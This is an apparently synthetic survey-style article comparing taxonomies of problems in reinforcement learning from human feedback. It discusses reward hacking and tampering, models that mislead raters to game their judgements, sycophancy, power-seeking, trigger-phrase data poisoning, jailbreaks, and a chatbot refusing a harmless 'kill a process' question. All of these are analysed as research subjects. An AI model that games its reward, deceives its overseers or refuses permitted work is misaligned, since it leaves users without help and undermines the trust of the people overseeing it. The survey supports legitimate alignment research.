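# Competing taxonomies of problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback

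## How RLHF works and why its problems get classified

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they can recognize good behavior but cannot write a formula that measures it, as is usually the case with a chatbot's answers. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. OpenAI credited the method when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and RLHF has since become a standard part of building language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one component of post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after its initial training on web text.

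Some models trained with RLHF tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy), some pad their answers, and some produce outputs that score well but are useless. Researchers have classified these failures by the training stage where they arise, by mismatches between objectives, by type of failure, by what the model exploits, or by which assumptions about human preferences break down. The same failure can therefore have a different name and a different suggested fix in each taxonomy. Most of the disagreement stems from how RLHF is structured.

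### From a comparison to a trained model

In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) follow an exchange from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. Someone asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL replies only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa as president at the time of its last update, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The person prefers GPT-4's answer.

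Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard RLHF recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how they built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts. About 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt in a larger set. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, and ranking takes much less work than writing an ideal answer from scratch.

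Preference labels are noisy and depend on the instructions labelers receive. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a different labeler would have reversed roughly one comparison in four. The team told labelers to prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because it cared most about those.

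In the second step, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons: a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The probability that a person prefers $y_c$ is then

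$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, on average over all pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

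Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5 (these scores are invented). The difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the person's actual choice is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would move the two scores toward the right order. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the probability or the loss. Comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

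The label does not record why the person preferred GPT-4's answer. That answer contains the right name, but it is also longer, more polite and more hedged. A reward model that gave credit for length alone would fit this pair, and only other comparisons, in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one, could correct it. With finite data, some of these errors remain. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data about 72% of the time, and those of other labelers about 70% of the time.

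The third step optimizes the policy, the researchers' term for the model in training, seen as a rule $\pi$ for choosing outputs. The policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big)$$

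The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy's distribution of outputs from moving away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model from before this step. For a single answer, the penalty is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If training makes the Ramaphosa answer three times as likely as before and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty reduces that answer's reward by about 0.11.

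The KL penalty exists because the reward is a measurable proxy for what the designers want. In the third step, the policy produces answers that no labeler has ever compared. One answer might name Ramaphosa and then add three paragraphs of caveats. If the reward model learned to score caveats highly in the second step, this answer outscores both of the original answers, and nobody notices the problem until someone collects new comparisons or a user complains. Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

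The method still worked. Labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Three variants of RLHF come up throughout the literature. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs with a simple classification loss and no separate reward model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with a model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model supplied the comparisons for harmlessness, while people still supplied those for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, takes the reward from a program, such as a unit test or a check of a mathematical answer.

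These variants make problems harder to classify because each removes or replaces a part that a classification might use as a heading. Removing a part also does not always remove the assumptions behind it. Liu and colleagues derive the DPO loss from the objective above and get the Bradley-Terry loss again, with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ replacing $r$. DPO therefore removes the reward model but still assumes that one number can express a preference.

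### Lists before classifications

The earliest list of problems that still shapes the discussion is in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), published four years before ChatGPT's release. The paper covers agents in general and draws its evidence mainly from video games. It separates learning what to achieve (the reward model) from learning how to achieve it (the policy), and lists five challenges in extending reward modeling to harder tasks.

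The first two concern data. The *amount of feedback* needed for an accurate reward model may be too expensive to collect. The *feedback distribution* matters because a reward model is reliable only on inputs similar to its training data, and the policy keeps producing new ones as it trains.

*Reward hacking* means collecting more reward than intended through a loophole. Leike and colleagues divided it into reward gaming, where the agent exploits an error in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Their example of gaming came from an earlier Atari experiment, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's score for the agent rose while the agent's game score fell sharply.

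*Unacceptable outcomes* are errors too costly to make even once during learning, such as an email that an assistant should never send.

The last of the five, the *reward-result gap*, has the most exact definition. It is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the trained policy appears to be maximizing, which is found by working backwards from the policy with an idealized version of inverse reinforcement learning. The gap can occur even when the reward model is correct, for example because the agent explored too little or training stalled early.

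The list was useful as a research agenda, but it is loose as a classification. Its headings name a cost, a statistical condition, a behavior, a degree of harm and a measured difference, so one problem can fall under several of them. Inputs crafted to fool a network, for example, appear in the discussions of reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes and the reward-result gap. Leike and colleagues did not claim that the list was exhaustive, and they deliberately set aside the large question of whose preferences the agent should follow and how to combine them when people disagree. That simplification was reasonable for a single agent with a single user, but it is harder to defend for a chatbot with millions of users. Such a chatbot's training mostly reflects the stated preferences of labelers and researchers, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged about the training of their own models.

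Lists of RLHF's problems grew longer after ChatGPT's release. An informal compendium from 2023 numbered twenty, including mode collapse (a loss of variety in a model's outputs), the cost of human labels, deception, and the ease with which anyone holding a model's weights can retrain it for other purposes. Its compiler expected some of the problems to fade as models improved, and acknowledged that several of the last ones on the list applied to every known training technique. The compiler was also unhappy with the arrangement and would have preferred two or three main problems. However, the compiler rejected an existing split between oversight failures and the potential for catastrophic outcomes as too coarse, because it grouped problems with different mechanisms.

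A list of twenty problems is too long to reason with, while a list of two hides differences that someone trying to fix a model needs to know about. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) observed that industry teams knew about many of the flaws but that little public work had been done to systematize them. They compiled a catalogue of 23 entries, sorted by training stage.

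### Four tests of a classification

A classification of problems can be judged by whether it covers every problem, whether each problem fits in only one category, whether different people sort the problems the same way, and whether a problem's category suggests how to fix it. Researchers have seldom tested classifications of RLHF's problems against these criteria, but they have applied some of them to classifications of other AI failures, and the results suggest what to expect for RLHF.

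A taxonomy can appear complete just by including a category for everything its named categories miss. Gaps are also hard to notice for people who have learned the labels, because they tend to see what the labels describe. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a sensible precaution in which three annotators described, in their own words, what had gone wrong in each of 200 failed runs before seeing the taxonomy. The researchers then mapped these descriptions onto the taxonomy's labels, so any description that fit no label would reveal a gap.

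The best evidence suggests that many problems do not fit in a single category. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) sorted the errors of twelve language models on mathematics problems into four categories, using a program that tried the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. Half of the failures (775 of 1,546) showed evidence for more than one category. Swapping the order of two tests changed the most common category in eleven of the twelve models. One category covers failures in which a model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Its share of failures ranged from 26% to 76% across all possible orders. Overlap is not necessarily a defect, and some annotation schemes deliberately allow several labels per error. But a claim that most of a method's problems are of one type depends on a rule for breaking ties, whether or not that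 rule is stated.

Beesetty also tested whether different people sort answers the same way, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Native speakers of eleven languages agreed almost completely with an AI judge on whether an answer was wrong (0.93), but hardly at all on whether the error fit the category being tested (0.09). The disagreement came mostly from how the definition had been presented to the judge. Two sets of human raters working from the same instructions agreed moderately well with each other (0.66), and when the AI judge received those instructions word for word, its agreement with the second set rose from 0.15 to 0.64.

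*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Two raters sorted 30 errors by AI judges into seven categories and agreed on 29. The researchers attribute this to definitions that refer to concrete, observable behavior. Classifications of RLHF's problems mostly refer to causes, such as a bad label, a misgeneralizing reward model, or a wrong assumption about preferences, and raters have to infer the cause from a transcript that may be consistent with several. Agreement on these classifications will probably be closer to Beesetty's first figure unless someone writes the definitions very carefully.

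In practice, the most important thing about a category is whether it points to a remedy. Leike and colleagues tried to make their categories useful in this way by matching ten approaches to their five challenges, but the matching is many-to-many, so knowing a problem's category only narrows the search for a remedy. For example, collecting feedback while the agent trains is meant to help with the amount of feedback, its distribution and reward hacking, and estimating the reward model's uncertainty is meant to help with the amount, the distribution and the reward-result gap.

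Putting a failure in the wrong category can lead researchers to look for its cause in the wrong place. Beesetty investigated why the AI judge found dropped details much more often than the human raters did, and traced much of the excess to two problems. The Bengali and Chinese translations of those problems had lost a clause that the reference answer depended on. The judge attributed the resulting mismatch to faulty reasoning by the models, but the translations needed fixing.

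## Dividing the problems by training stage

A developer whose model flatters its users can use a classification by training stage to identify which part of the training to change, provided that the problem has a single source. Casper and colleagues published their classification in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, and surveys from 2026 still cite it.

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (Casper et al., 2023) groups problems under four headings: human feedback, the reward model, the policy, and training the reward model and policy together. It also labels each problem *tractable* or *fundamental*. Better methods could deal with a tractable problem within RLHF. A fundamental problem is serious enough that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

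The table lists all 23 entries in shortened form. The reasons in the last column come from an appendix to the paper. "Marginal" marks the five labels that the authors consider close calls.

| Stage | Problem | Label | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Finding representative raters and getting good work from them is hard | Tractable | Better selection and training of raters |
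| Human feedback | Some raters have harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | Better selection and training of raters |
| Human feedback | A single rater can poison the data | Tractable | Better selection and quality checks |
| Human feedback | Raters make simple mistakes for lack of time, attention or care | Tractable (marginal) | Better working conditions and quality checks help, but some mistakes will remain |
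| Human feedback | Raters see only part of the situation | Tractable | Developers can show raters everything the policy observes |
| Human feedback | Raters cannot judge difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited |
| Human feedback | Models can mislead raters and so game their judgements | Fundamental | People remain fallible, especially when a policy learns to exploit it |
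| Human feedback | Data collection can introduce harmful biases | Tractable | Better data curation |
| Human feedback | Cost trades off against quality | Fundamental | Diverse, high-quality examples take more effort |
| Human feedback | Rich feedback trades off against efficient feedback | Fundamental | Richer annotations take more effort |
| Reward model | One person's values are hard to express as a reward function | Fundamental (marginal) | Better modeling helps, but nobody can model context perfectly |
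| Reward model | One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | This is a limit of AI alignment in general |
| Reward model | Reward models can misgeneralize even from correct labels | Fundamental (marginal) | Better sampling helps, but a finite sample cannot cover unlimited cases |
| Reward model | Optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking | Fundamental | Hacking is always possible while the reward model is imperfect |
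| Reward model | Evaluating reward models is difficult and expensive | Tractable | Thorough and expensive evaluations |
| Policy | Optimizing policies effectively is still hard | Tractable | Progress in reinforcement learning |
| Policy | Adversaries can exploit policies | Tractable (marginal) | Robust optimization helps, but certified robustness has proved out of reach |
| Policy | Policies can fail in deployment even after perfectly correct rewards | Fundamental (marginal) | Better sampling helps, but a finite sample cannot cover unlimited cases |
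| Policy | Optimal agents tend to seek power | Fundamental | Power is useful to agents |
| Policy | The pretrained model introduces biases | Tractable | Better base models |
| Policy | Reinforcement learning contributes to mode collapse | Tractable | Training that aims for a desired distribution of outputs |
| Joint training | Training both models together shifts the data | Tractable | Synchronous learning or other strategies |
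| Joint training | Efficiency is hard to balance against overfitting by the policy | Tractable | Better training methods |

Ten problems fall under feedback, five under the reward model, six under the policy and two under joint training. Thirteen are tractable and ten are fundamental. Four of the five reward-model problems are fundamental, compared with four of the ten feedback problems, two of the six policy problems and neither of the joint-training problems. Much of the evidence comes from models from 2022 and 2023, so the findings about particular models describe older systems.

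### Judging each stage as if the earlier ones had worked

A wrong label can damage the reward model and then the policy, so the stage headings alone don't determine where a problem belongs. Casper and colleagues begin each group with a condition that, in effect, assumes the earlier stages worked. Reward-model problems make it hard to train a good reward model even from high-quality feedback, and policy problems can produce a poor policy even when the reward model accurately reflects human evaluations.

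One can apply this rule with two thought experiments. If a problem would disappear with perfect feedback, it belongs under feedback. If it would disappear only if the reward model also scored every answer just as people would, it belongs under the reward model. If it would remain even then, it belongs under the policy.

The entry on types of feedback includes a numerical example in which an evaluator always values actions of type A at 1. The evaluator values actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their merit in the other 60% and values them at 0. If the evaluator gives scores, B averages 4 and beats A. If the evaluator only picks the better of two actions, A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to those choices gives A the higher reward, by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and the policy learns to produce A. The problem belongs under feedback because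 the fitting and the optimization both worked as intended, and collecting scores would have fixed this case. But scores take more effort to give and raters use scales inconsistently, so the entry describes a trade-off.

A reward model can misgeneralize even when every label is correct. For example, it can fit the comparison about South Africa's president by rewarding length. More data would rule out that error, but several reward functions can fit the feedback even when the data are unlimited. Misgeneralization belongs under the reward model because a reward model that scored answers as people do would, by definition, solve the problem.

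Adversarial attacks remain a problem in both thought experiments. A policy trained with a perfect reward signal may perform its task well and generalize to many situations, yet still fail when someone searches for its weak points. Casper and colleagues cite policies with superhuman performance that failed catastrophically against other policies built to exploit them. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions, are in the same category.

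The rule cannot place the two joint-training problems, because in joint training the stages form a loop. If a reward model slightly underrates short answers, for example, the policy learns to write long ones. When developers collect new comparisons of the policy's outputs, few of the pairs contain a short answer, so raters have little chance to correct the error. In general, features the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, and features it underrates disappear. Developers can avoid the loop by keeping a fixed set of old comparisons, but the reward model then has to score answers unlike any it learned from.

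The other joint problem is how often to collect new labels. Collecting them too often wastes information in the existing labels, while collecting them too rarely lets the policy drift to answers that the reward model scores unreliably. The paper calls both problems tractable, but its suggestion for the shifting data is only partly convincing. It recommends synchronous learning, which keeps the comparisons up to date but also creates the loop.

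### Who can act on a problem

Placing a problem at a stage also indicates who can address it. Most of the tractable feedback problems concern how companies manage raters. Payment is often per example, which gives raters a reason to cut corners, and changing the reward model or the policy would not remove that incentive. Selecting raters is also a management decision. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had selected raters partly for their agreement with researchers' judgements. Casper and colleagues saw a clear selection effect there, but the cause of the political bias that others had measured in ChatGPT remained unclear.

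The people who train the reward model seem to have much less room for improvement, since only one of their five problems is tractable. But that proportion deserves little weight because it depends on how finely the paper divides each group. For example, the first two feedback entries have identical remedies and could easily have been one.

The paper's remedies come under the same three headings:

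- For feedback, they include AI assistance for raters, comments on specific parts of an answer, supervision of intermediate steps, rewards derived from written instructions, and human demonstrations.
- For the reward model, they include direct rewards from people in safety-critical situations, separate scores for separate objectives, and methods that keep track of how uncertain the learned reward is.
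- For the policy, they include using human feedback during pretraining, and supervised learning alongside or instead of reinforcement learning.

A remedy listed under one stage can still depend on another. Using human feedback during pretraining is listed as a policy remedy, but it relies on a reward model to filter, weight or annotate the text, so an inaccurate reward model would undermine it too. AI assistance for raters shifts part of the difficulty to the assisting model, which must itself be aligned. In three experiments that the paper cites, people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. Joint training has no remedies section, but its entries include a few suggestions, such as measuring how far the policy has moved from its starting point or tracking how much several reward models disagree.

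Casper and colleagues also use these headings to organize the details that companies should disclose to the public or to auditors. Under feedback, a company would explain how it selected and trained its raters. Under the reward model, it would give the loss function and explain whether training treats disagreement among raters as noise. Under the policy, it would report evaluations, including tests of whether the model can deceive people. An auditor who finds a fault could then check the records for the relevant stage.

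The stages do not cover everything in the disclosure list either, so it has an additional heading, systemic safety measures, for audits, expected failures and plans for monitoring a model after release. The list also puts the description of the pretraining data under human feedback, whereas the catalogue treats biases from pretraining as a policy problem.

### One failure under several headings

Sycophancy appears in three entries of the catalogue. In the entry on biased raters, it means pandering to what raters already believe, and it is tractable because developers can select and train raters better. In the entry on misleading raters, it is a way of winning undeserved approval, and it is fundamental because people will always be fallible. In the entry on power-seeking, it is an example of a policy influencing the people it talks to, which makes it a fundamental problem at the policy stage.

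Listing one behavior under several entries is defensible, because the entries mostly describe causes and one behavior can have several. But the three causes call for different responses. If raters are biased, replacing them would reduce pandering, but this would do little if they were unbiased and easy to persuade. Choosing better or more skeptical raters might not stop a policy that had learned to steer conversations away from difficult topics. A developer cannot tell from a flattering model's transcripts which cause is responsible, so the catalogue does not help them choose among the three possible repairs.

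The sorting rule favors placing sycophancy in the feedback stage. Its test for policy problems assumes a reward model that reflects human *evaluations*, and those evaluations can reward flattery. A policy that flatters such raters has learned the behavior that the reward model rewards. Sycophancy could also be listed in a fourth place, under biases from the pretrained model, which would be just as suitable. Casper and colleagues note that sycophancy occurs in pretrained models too, and that the evidence available in 2023 left it unclear how much of it RLHF caused.

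Reward hacking appears only under the reward model, and the rule supports that placement because a perfect reward model would leave nothing to hack. However, an imperfect reward model does no harm until someone optimizes a policy against it, and the amount of harm depends partly on choices at the policy stage. Language models trained without a KL penalty often learned to produce nonsense, and in experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), which the paper cites, more capable agents were more likely to hack their rewards. A team could therefore reduce reward hacking by adjusting the KL penalty without changing the reward model.

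The feedback stage also contributes to reward hacking. Reward models learn what people approve of, which can differ from what benefits them, and the entry on reward hacking lists this difference among the causes. On this account, reward hacking can begin with the feedback even though it appears only once there is a policy.

A similar problem affects the catalogue's example of bias from pretraining. If confident answers tend to be correct in the base model's outputs, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly and the policy will become more confident. The catalogue lists this as a problem with the policy, but the rule, strictly applied, would place it one stage earlier because the mistake reaches the policy through the reward model.

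These placements matter more because developers have difficulty testing one stage at a time, for reasons given in the catalogue's entry on evaluating reward models. Developers use a reward model because they do not know the true reward, so they usually evaluate it by training a policy against it and asking people to judge the results. Those results also depend on the training algorithm, the size of the policy and the amount of computation. The people who judge them may share the blind spots of the people who supplied the training labels. The rule for policy problems assumes that the reward model accurately reflects human evaluations, and in practice nobody can fully check that assumption.

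### A better model of feedback moves the boundary

The boundary between feedback and the reward model depends on how one describes the feedback. Casper and colleagues begin with the usual simplified description:

$$x_i \sim \pi_\theta, \qquad y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$$

The base model $\pi_\theta$ produces an example $x_i$, typically a pair of answers. A single human $\mathcal{H}$, whose wishes fit some reward function, gives feedback $y_i$, with random noise $\epsilon_i$. In an appendix, the authors reject this description as wrong in several ways and replace it with

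$$\mathcal{H}_j^{\text{sample}},\, \mathcal{H}_j^{\text{feedback}} \sim \Delta\mathcal{H}$$

$$x_i \sim s\big(\pi_\theta, \mathcal{H}_j^{\text{sample}}, c_i^{\text{sample}}\big), \qquad y_i = f\big(v(\pi_\theta, x_i), \mathcal{H}_j^{\text{feedback}}, c_i^{\text{feedback}}\big)$$

Here $\Delta\mathcal{H}$ is a distribution over people, so different raters can want different things. The sampling process $s$ allows a person to help create the example, as when raters hold open-ended conversations with a chatbot. A malicious rater could also use this process to poison the data, for example by rewarding harmful behavior whenever a certain phrase appears. The function $v$ determines what the rater sees, which may be less than the whole situation, such as a flat image of a three-dimensional scene in one robotics experiment. The two contexts $c_i$ allow the same person to behave differently at different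 times.

The corrected description undermines part of the classification. The catalogue lists the diversity of human preferences and their dependence on context as problems with the reward model, because a single reward function cannot represent them. The appendix describes both as properties of the feedback process. The two views are compatible, since varied feedback causes trouble only when developers fit one function to it. But the catalogue's heading suggests only one response, fitting a model with more than one reward function. A team could instead record who gave each label and in what situation.

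The model also appears in two places in the new equations. It helps produce the examples, and it can affect what raters see, for instance if they use tools that inspect its internal workings. Developers often repeat the three steps with an updated policy, and the feedback then depends on the results of the previous round. This loop is therefore a normal part of the process, although the catalogue includes it only in two joint-training entries.

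### How firm the two labels are

The appendix that explains the labels calls the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft. The five marginal cases concern these labels, not the assignment of problems to stages. Reversing all five labels would only reduce the total number of fundamental problems from ten to nine, but the number among the reward model's five problems would fall from four to two. The impression that the reward model is the hardest part of RLHF to fix therefore depends on two marginal labels.

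Some of the labels are hard to reconcile. The appendix uses almost the same words to explain why misgeneralization is labeled fundamental for both reward models and policies: better sampling can and should help, but no finite sample covers every case. Adversarial attacks are labeled tractable, even though, according to the appendix, guaranteed robustness against realistic attacks has not been achieved in practice. An attacker succeeds by finding cases that the training did not cover, so the finite-sample argument seems to apply to adversarial attacks too.

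By definition, overcoming a fundamental problem requires a method other than RLHF. But the appendix describes the problem of a diverse society as a limit of AI alignment itself, so abandoning RLHF would not overcome it. Anyone using the label "fundamental" to decide whether to look for a replacement for RLHF would need to separate such problems from those that come from training on human ratings.

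Casper and colleagues also word their entry on reward hacking more strongly than they justify it. They write that optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking, but in the appendix they claim only that hacking will always be possible. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, supports the weaker claim. It treats a gap between proxy and target as something to measure in each case, because improving the proxy can leave the target better, unchanged or worse. Casper and colleagues do cite a proof that reward hacking is to be expected by default under mild conditions. That is a reason to look for the problem, but it doesn't show how severe the problem is in a particular model.

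### How later surveys redraw the stages

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in September 2025, reviews methods in the order of training but traces most problems to errors in the reward model. Chaudhari and colleagues assume that feedback reveals the true reward exactly and that the reward model fits every collected example. These assumptions express Casper and colleagues' rule mathematically, and the error that remains is misgeneralization to prompts and answers outside the data.

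Raters see almost none of the answers that a language model could write. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (word pieces), there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token answers. Most of these are gibberish, and a reward model can score many answers correctly without having seen them, so the share of answers that raters see does not alone determine how often the reward model will be wrong.

Chaudhari and colleagues then follow the errors into the policy. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy for a given reward model has the form

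$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers, and the reward model wrongly scores the worse one one point higher. With $\beta = 5$, the trained policy chooses the worse answer 55% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ it does so 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ almost always. A large $\beta$ limits the damage from wrong scores, but it also limits the benefit from correct ones. The error starts in the reward model, which supports the paper's emphasis on that stage, but $\beta$, which is set at the policy stage, determines how much the error matters.

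An example from Chaudhari and colleagues shows how useful the distinction between stages can be. An early Llama 2 chat model refused to answer "How to kill a process?", a question about stopping a computer program. They link the refusal to imperfect rewards that misgeneralized from violent requests. But a policy could also have overgeneralized from correct rewards, which would make this a policy problem in the earlier catalogue. Someone with access to the reward model could check by comparing its scores for the refusal and a normal answer. If the refusal scored higher, the reward model would need fixing, but if it scored lower, the fault would more likely lie in the policy.

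Surveys also disagree about what the stages are. *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) and Liu and colleagues both list three: supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, reward modeling, and policy optimization. Collecting comparisons then becomes part of reward modeling. Under this scheme, 15 of the 23 entries in the 2023 catalogue would fall under reward modeling, which would group raters' working conditions with the mathematics of reward functions. However, mistakes in the human-written answers would clearly belong under supervised fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues have no heading for them, and treat everything before feedback collection as an optional preliminary step. Their version is easier to apply outside language models, for example in control and robotics, where many RLHF techniques originated, according to Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey of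 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Liu and colleagues instead sort the statistical difficulties by question. They ask whose preferences the data represent, how to collect feedback efficiently, how reliably the reward can be estimated, and how errors in that estimate carry over to a policy trained on it. The last question concerns the connection between stages. A rule that assumes the earlier stages worked leaves out that connection.

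In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) divides the data side more finely into three steps: generating candidate answers, evaluating them, and converting the evaluations into scores, pairs or rankings that an algorithm can use. The 2023 catalogue combines the last two steps under feedback. In the example with actions A and B, the evaluator overlooks B's merit during evaluation, while the difference between 1 and 10 is lost when a judgement is converted into a bare choice between two options. Better raters would address the first problem, and a different data format would address the second. Song also discusses remedies for mode collapse under candidate generation, whereas the 2023 catalogue treats mode collapse as a policy problem.

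DPO is the hardest method to classify by training stage. The 2023 catalogue counts a method as RLHF only if it fits a reward model, which DPO does not, but DPO still has some of the problems filed under the reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO overoptimizes in the same pattern as methods with an explicit reward model. The survey links each failure to a design choice instead of a stage. It attributes overoptimization to errors in the proxy reward, a preference for long answers to bias in the reward model, and distribution shift to the limits of a fixed dataset. It also includes likelihood displacement, a failure specific to DPO in which training can make even the preferred answer less probable. The survey attributes this to an asymmetry in how DPO's updates treat preferred and rejected answers.

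Classifying problems by design choice has the advantage that each cause comes with a possible change, such as correcting scores for length or collecting fresh data. But one method may involve choices that another doesn't, so the list has to grow as methods multiply. *EvalSafetyGap* accepts this and recommends judging each method's limitations separately, since the methods differ in objectives, data and implementation.

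Information lost between stages is also hard to place in a stage-based list, because every stage can do its own job well. For example, annotators may write detailed critiques that developers then reduce to a single score or a choice between two answers. A team may also train a model on feedback about each step of its reasoning but evaluate only the final answers, which leaves any improvement in the reasoning unmeasured. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) organizes its survey by the form of the feedback for this reason.

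The survey tried to measure what is lost when feedback is reduced to a choice. It used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators chose between two answers, scored the strength of their preference and explained it in words. The scores and explanations added little to the individual choices when predicting which answer most annotators preferred, which is unsurprising because the majority preference is an aggregate of those choices. The explanations were much more informative about how strongly an annotator preferred one answer. They supplied about 0.89 bits of information beyond the choice, compared with roughly zero when the researchers shuffled the explanations among annotators.

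## Dividing the problems by mismatches between objectives

A team can train an accurate reward model, raise its policy's reward steadily, and still end up with a chatbot that refuses harmless requests. This failure is hard to place in a classification by stage. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, therefore classify the links between the parts of RLHF instead of the parts. They call the underlying problem objective mismatch. Developers score the parts on different objectives and wrongly assume that success on one brings success on another.

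*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper with no experiments. Other researchers have measured several of the correlations it questions, and most are weaker than practitioners commonly assume. Their results also suggest that the links are harder to separate than the paper implies.

### Good predictions and poor control

The idea comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a dynamics model that predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Training adjusts this model to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. A planner then uses the model to look for the actions with the highest expected reward. Because training ignores reward, it gives no more weight to a prediction the whole plan depends on than to one about a situation the agent will never meet.

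In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether better predictions gave better control. They used two standard simulations, one of a cart balancing a pole and one of a running two-legged figure called a half cheetah. They trained 1,000 dynamics models for the cart and 2,400 for the half cheetah. For each model, they compared the likelihood it assigned to recorded data with the reward the planner earned when using it. On data from expert runs, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more. This trend weakened as the data covered more of the possible situations, and there was no clear trend on data spread across all of them.

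The team then deliberately tried to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They started with a model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 on the cart task, where expert runs earned more than 179. An automated search altered only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions were much the same as before except at one moment, when a small difference changed the outcome. The search proves only that such models exist, so the 3,400 ordinary models are better evidence of what normal training produces.

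Lambert and colleagues also tried a remedy that gave more weight in training to situations close to the best known run. The planner then learned the cart task from fewer examples, but the method requires knowing the best run in advance. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed the growing number of remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Many of them do not carry over to RLHF. Developers can check the true reward for a simulated cart, but for a chatbot they have only a reward model, trained on the preferences of people other than the chatbot's users.

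### Three links and three assumptions

Lambert and Calandra divide RLHF into the reward model, the policy and the evaluation tools. Developers judge the reward model by how well it predicts raters' choices. They judge the policy by the reward model's score during training, and the finished chatbot by benchmarks, human comparisons or another model's evaluation. The link between each pair of parts rests on an assumption that can fail.

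The link between the reward model and the policy rests on the assumption that a policy improves as long as its reward rises. This assumption fails when the policy exploits an error in the reward model, such as too much credit for caveats. The reward-result gap of Leike and colleagues would also belong to this link. Lambert and Calandra argue that the habit of using extra computation to find "stable" training runs with rising reward makes the problem worse. Such a search can select runs that exploit the reward model. They consider this link the most engineering-heavy of the three and the one where progress is most likely.

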